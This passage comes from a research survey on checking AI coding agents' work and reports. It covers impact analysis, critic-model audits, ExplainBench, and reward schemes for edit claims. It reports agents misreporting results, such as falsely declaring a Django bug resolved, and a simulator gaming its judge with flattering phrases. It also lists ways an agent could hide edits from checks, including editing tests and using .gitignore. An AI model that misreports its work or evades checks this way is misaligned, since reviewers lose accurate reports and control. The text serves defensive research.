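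### How accurate impact analysis is

Stengg and colleagues tested impact analysis on 263 bug-fixing commits from 22 Java projects. Three of the researchers sorted the changes by hand into those that fixed the reported bug, those that were needed as a consequence, and those that were unrelated. Of these changes, their tool, katIA, receives only the fix and has to predict the consequential ones. It first uses static analysis to collect the direct callers and callees of each changed method, along with similar links for classes and fields. A language model then uses the bug report to add or remove candidates.

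Precision and recall here refer to the code that needed editing as a consequence of the fix. The figures are averages over the commits.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Static step alone | 15.8% | 23.5% |
| Refined by GPT-5.4 Mini | 18.7% | 19.8% |
| Refined by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| Refined by Qwen3 Coder Plus | 32.2% | 28.6% |
| Refined by three Gemini 2.5 Flash agents in turn | 32.9% | 33.8% |

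Even the best version missed about two-thirds of the code that needed editing, and about two-thirds of its predictions were wrong. Results can also vary between runs. Qwen3 Coder Plus gave the same answer three times in a row for only 110 of the 263 commits.

Stengg and colleagues count code as impacted only if the developers also had to create or edit it. `server.py` behaves differently after the agent's change but needed no edit, so they would count flagging it as an error. The reported precision therefore probably understates how often a tool's flags would be correct for a reviewer who wants to know what behaves differently.

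Other choices raise the precision. Stengg and colleagues excluded 117 of the 400 commits they examined because these didn't contain both a fix and a consequence. If a commit needed no other edits, every prediction would have been a false alarm, and a well-contained parser change may be such a commit.

Recall is low partly because the static step ignores indirect callers, so it would have found `start` but not `main`. It also ignores external libraries and reflection (Java's counterpart to the `getattr` call above), and it finds nothing when the fix is a newly added method. Following callers all the way back, as in the `parse_port` example, should raise recall but also cause more false alarms.

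People also find the task hard. On 100 commits that all three researchers labeled, any two researchers' lists of impacted code overlapped by only about half. They settled these labels by majority vote and discussion, but each then labeled another 100 commits alone.

A stronger model still struggles if it has too little information. *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025) gave GPT-5 a link to the repository and the names of the changed code for 40 commits. GPT-5's median precision and recall were both zero. Its predictions improved when the prompt also included the changed lines, which suggests that an agent asked to find everything its edit affects should at least receive the diff.

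All of these measurements use commits by human developers, so they may not carry over to agents' patches. *Architecture-Aware Multi-Design Generation for Repository-Level Feature Addition* (2026) applies impact analysis to patches written by language models. Its system, RAIM, produces several candidate patches for a new feature. For each patch, it lists the modified functions, counts the places that call them, and reruns a filtered set of the project's tests. It then uses the results to choose a patch. A reviewer could use the same list to check "I only touched the parser" by asking the agent to name every caller of the changed functions and state what each one will do differently.

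## Second-model audits and training rewards that use diffs

Checking a report like the one on `parse_port` takes several kinds of evidence, and few reviewers will gather all of it for every edit. A second language model can do some of this work before the user sees the result. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) tests how best to set up such an audit.

### Four ways to audit finished work

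A harness is the program around a language model that gives it tools and instructions and determines when its work is done. Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of building checks into a harness. In four of them, a separate model called the critic audits the work after the agent finishes. The critic gets the task description and a shell in the agent's workspace, and is instructed not to change the agent's files. If the critic reports problems, the agent receives the findings and revises the work. The harness accepts the revision without another audit.

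The four designs differ in whether the critic receives only the diff or also the full session, including the agent's reasoning, messages and commands. They also differ in whether the critic is instructed to draw up a checklist from the task alone or from the task and the agent's claims.

Seven coding models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, attempted 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified. The plan was for each model to try each task three times. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a fairly cheap model.

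| Critic sees | Checklist comes from | Terminal-Bench solved | Gain in points | SWE-bench Verified solved | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | | 55.1% | | 70.9% | |
| Diff | Task | 62.0% | 6.9 | 77.5% | 6.6 |
| Diff | Task and claims | 62.7% | 5.9 | 76.0% | 5.1 |
| Diff and session | Task | 64.6% | 9.5 | 74.9% | 3.9 |
| Diff and session | Task and claims | 63.5% | 8.4 | 77.0% | 6.1 |

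The 5.9-point gain in the third row starts from a slightly different baseline, 56.8%.

The critic that did best on Terminal-Bench, which saw the session and started from the task, did worst on SWE-bench Verified. If all runs are treated as independent, these averages have a standard error of roughly 2.5 to 3 points, about as large as the gaps between the four designs. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic the task and the diff, partly because critics that also read the session cost 29% to 43% more. Diff-based critics also did better on a third set of tasks, 18 visual ones such as building a small game, where people compared the results without knowing which had been audited.

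All four critic designs raised the average score on both benchmarks, so the evidence that a critic helps is stronger than the evidence for any one design. The total cost, including revisions, rose by 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified. The gain depends heavily on the coding model. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 13.8 to 20.7 points, while the other six models gained 1.9 to 4.8 points on average.

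These results don't give the critic's own error rates, because the share of solved tasks combines its errors with successful repairs. A critic can approve faulty work, or object to sound work and lead the agent to break it. Even with the best design, 35% of the Terminal-Bench runs failed. In one failed run under a diff-based design, the critic correctly found that canceled jobs didn't finish their cleanup, but the run hit its 45-minute limit before the agent fixed the problem.

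Some of the gain may come from the objection itself rather than from what the critic found. In another design, the harness told the agent that an automated check had found the task incomplete, regardless of the state of its work. When the harness could also send this message late in an unfinished run, it raised the averages by 6.0 and 6.2 points, close to the best critic's gain on SWE-bench Verified. But designs that rejected the work this way cost 48% to 76% more than the baseline. Asking the agent to re-read its changes before finishing added less than one point, which is consistent with the limited success of the agents that Goel and colleagues asked to justify their own hunks.

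### A diff as a map for the audit

The critics that start from claims have instructions to read the diff as a map of the audit. The prompt explains that the diff "tells you WHERE to look, never what is TRUE". The critic then works in three steps:

1. It lists the task's requirements and weights them by importance. For each hunk, it asks what the change assumes and what it could break, and it looks for requirements that no hunk touches. Every "tested", "works" or "done" that it finds becomes another item to check.
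2. It runs the program as a user would and works out the expected result from the task, without reusing the agent's reasoning or calling the agent's internal functions.
3. It marks a requirement as met only if a test that it ran demonstrates this. If it can't run the decisive check, it has to report the item as unverified.

On the `parse_port` diff, the first step would raise a question about `s.strip()`, and the critic would then try an integer and some blank strings. Searching for requirements that no hunk touches matters because many false reports concern code the agent never edited. For example, one agent reported that all the changes were in place when the inline controls were still text boxes.

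In one Terminal-Bench run, Qwen3.7-Max translated a COBOL program into Python and reported success after its own comparisons. The diff showed where the new code was, but the critic found an error through differential testing, by running both programs on a payment larger than the payer's balance. The Python version wrote a minus sign into a field that has no sign in COBOL, which made the record one character too long. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed the benchmark's tests.

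A diff contains few claims, apart from comments and perhaps commit messages. The critic would also need the `parse_port` report to audit its claim that "Behavior is unchanged". Zhang and colleagues measured whether the task was solved, not whether the agent's final report was accurate, so their results don't show which combination is best at catching false reports.

More auditing helped a little on Terminal-Bench. A critic with the diff and a checklist based on claims reached 62.7% with one audit, 65.6% with two successive rounds and 66.1% with four. Four separate critics reached 65.8% and cost 19% less in total than four rounds.

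### Can a reader trust the explanation?

Pan, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ExplainBench*, tested what a reader would conclude from agents' explanations. They used 297 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and the explanations that five agents gave in their final step. GPT-5-mini read each explanation without the patch and answered four multiple-choice questions.

| | Whole program | One function |
|---|---|---|
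| What the fix should do | Which condition completes this test for the bug? | Which expression best describes the change the developers intended? |
| What the patch did | Does this test pass or fail before and after the patch, and with what error? | Which expression has a different value after the patch? |

Pan and colleagues determined the correct answers by running the developers' fix for questions about intent and the agent's patch for questions about effect. Each question also includes the option of answering that the explanation is insufficient. An agent's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the four kinds of question. A blank explanation scores zero, which suggests that the model isn't guessing from the question alone.

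Agents that fixed more bugs did not necessarily explain their patches better. Trae-agent solved the most tasks but ranked fourth for explanations, while OpenHands ranked fourth for tasks solved and first for explanations. This is partly because OpenHands must supply a summary to submit its work and trae-agent doesn't. The explanation ranking therefore reflects what each harness requires as well as how accurate its model is.

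The most worrying result is that in 79.30% of cases where a patch failed the test for the bug, GPT-5-mini still concluded from the explanation that the test would pass. In one example, Django should have raised an error when a list of folders included an application's own default folder, but the check failed if the list held that folder as a path object instead of a string. The agent rewrote a check for duplicate entries, reported that 59 of 59 tests had passed, and declared the issue "completely resolved". The diff shows a plausible edit a few lines above the faulty comparison, but the comparison itself is unchanged.

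Pan and colleagues then built an audit agent, also based on GPT-5-mini. It receives the issue, the patch and the explanation, writes tests, and runs them before and after the patch. If the results contradict the explanation, the agent corrects it and gives the evidence. In the Django case, it added a caveat that the error still wouldn't appear. The audits raised the five agents' scores by 10.9% on average and cost about five cents each. The benchmark may favor this method somewhat, since the audit agent runs tests and two of the four questions are about tests.

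These audits correct one report at a time. Using their verdicts in training as well might teach agents to write more accurate reports.

### Scoring edit claims in training

Reinforcement learning usually scores coding agents on whether their code passes tests, which doesn't directly reward them for describing their work accurately. In their study of work reports, Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the task. A scoring system could do this by sending each kind of edit claim to a checker that can confirm or refute it.

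- For claims about location, a script compares snapshots of the files from before and after the agent's work, including untracked files. No model has to judge the result.
- For claims about behavior, the system runs both versions on permitted inputs or attempts a proof. A counterexample makes the claim false and a proof makes it true. A run without a mismatch settles neither, so "behavior is unchanged" stays unscored. The narrower claim "no difference on 2,000 generated strings" can be scored, because a log shows whether that run took place.
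- Claims that no record can settle stay unscored. Examples are a statement about a service that the system can't reach, or a prediction about future maintenance.

Suppose that a true claim earns 1 point, a false one costs 2, and an unscored one counts as 0. The `parse_port` report would then score −1:

| Claim | Evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "I only touched the parser" | Only `config/parser.py` differs between the snapshots | 1 |
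| "Behavior is unchanged" | With a blank `PORT`, the server used to stop and now starts on port 8080 | −2 |
| "the change is minimal" | No task or oracle to measure it against | 0 |

The system here treats "I only touched the parser" as a claim about files. Such interpretations have to be settled before training, or the same sentence could earn a point in one run and lose two in another. The system can score a claim that a patch is minimal once the task is specified, which should be easy in training because every exercise has a task. It would also need to define "minimal", because for a task such as treating a blank port as no port, the agent's patch is 1-minimal but isn't the smallest.

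A language model would still have to find the claims in the agent's prose and classify each one. If the model misses a false claim, the agent isn't penalized for it.

Other researchers have used parts of this scheme. *C-World* (2026), which creates practice environments for agents that use tools, scores checkable properties from execution logs, such as whether the agent called its tools in the right order. Three language models vote on less clear-cut properties, such as whether the agent completed the task. Zhu et al. and Ke et al. rewarded models for smaller edits, but not for true statements about those edits. Yang et al. propose feedback on individual claims, but say its effect on agents' honesty and work is untested.

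### When silence is the safest report

If training only penalizes false claims, an agent can avoid every penalty by claiming nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore propose a test that compares an overstated, an accurate and an over-hedged report of the same work. The over-hedged report withholds things that the agent has established. All three should get the same credit for the task but different reporting scores.

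The three reports for `parse_port` might look like this. The last two columns score each report's accuracy about which files changed and about whether any permitted input now gives a different result.

| Report | Penalty of 2 for false claims only | With 1 point for each correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated: "Only `config/parser.py` changed. Behavior is unchanged." | −2 | −1 |
| Accurate: "Only `config/parser.py` changed. Blank text now returns `None` instead of raising an error." | 0 | 2 |
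| Over-hedged: "I made some changes. Please check that everything still works." | 0 | 0 |

With penalties alone, the accurate report scores no better than the useless one. Credit for correct answers gives the accurate report a higher score, but an agent that chooses which claims to make could pad its report with trivial truths, such as that the file still contains a function. A fixed list of questions, as in ExplainBench, removes this incentive.

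The size of the penalty determines how sure an agent should be before it makes a claim. Suppose a true claim earns 1, a false one costs λ, silence earns 0, and the agent believes that the claim is true with probability *p*. Making the claim pays off on average if

*p* − λ(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 2 for a wrong claim, the agent should report a finding when it is more than two-thirds sure. With a penalty of 9, it should be more than 90% sure, so it would leave out many useful but uncertain findings. ExplainBench gives zero for both a wrong answer and an insufficient explanation, which corresponds to a penalty of 0. That is reasonable for comparing agents, but as a training reward it would encourage them to state guesses as facts.

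The agent also needs a way to express uncertainty without losing credit for what it knows. For the tooltip that an agent counted in seven places, Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful correction would still list the places the agent had updated and flag the chart button it had missed. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but it would hide the updates the agent did make.

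### When training teaches agents to fool the checker

Yang and colleagues also warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. Their own checker, FaithDetector, missed about 13% of the unfaithful claims in its test. An agent trained against it would receive higher rewards for the kinds of false claim the detector misses, so those could become more common while the measured error rate fell.

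Their main evidence comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a model that simulates an agent's environment by predicting what the terminal or website would return for a given command. During reinforcement learning, a judge model rated each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy and realism. The simulator learned to raise its scores without making its predictions more accurate, by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" or repeating key terms from the judge's instructions.

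The Qwen team used three countermeasures. The judge saw only the predicted output, not the simulator's reasoning. The judge had to look for an exact match in content with one correct form, so self-praise there did not raise the score. A program marked the predictions right or wrong for some of the data. The team reports that training with this combined reward was stable and that the program's verdicts reduced the gaming.

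The team combined the judge's ratings and the program's verdicts in a ratio of 9 to 1. If these are weights within a single score, the program's verdict does little to offset a persuasive falsehood. Both parts are scaled to a maximum of 25, so a failed check lowers the score by at most 2.5 points, while flattery that raises the judge's rating by 3 points adds 2.7. For claims about which files changed, a scoring system could avoid this trade-off by using the diff result whenever it contradicts the judge's rating.

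The simulator was not a coding agent describing its own edits, so its behavior shows that this kind of gaming is possible but not how common it would be in work reports. Judges also differ in how easily they are fooled. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which persuasive but empty answers won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a GPT-4 model, though more structured attacks did better.

Gaming doesn't require reinforcement learning either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score. The judge favored certain keywords, so the program had the agent wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The same judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories, so testing it only on the tuning examples would have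 greatly overstated its accuracy.

An agent's explanations are less likely to mislead checks that run code, but the agent can still tamper with what those checks examine. It could edit a test, or add a file's name to `.gitignore` so that an ordinary diff omits the file. It could also add the comment "accepts digits only" to `parse_port`. A system that reads the permitted inputs from the new code would then reject a blank string as a counterexample. The scoring system should therefore compare full snapshots from outside the agent's workspace, and take the tests and the permitted inputs from the base version.

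For claims that still need a judge, researchers can keep a second check out of training, such as a sample of reports labeled by people. If the judge's scores rise while the share of accurate reports in that sample stays flat, the agent is probably learning to exploit the judge's errors.
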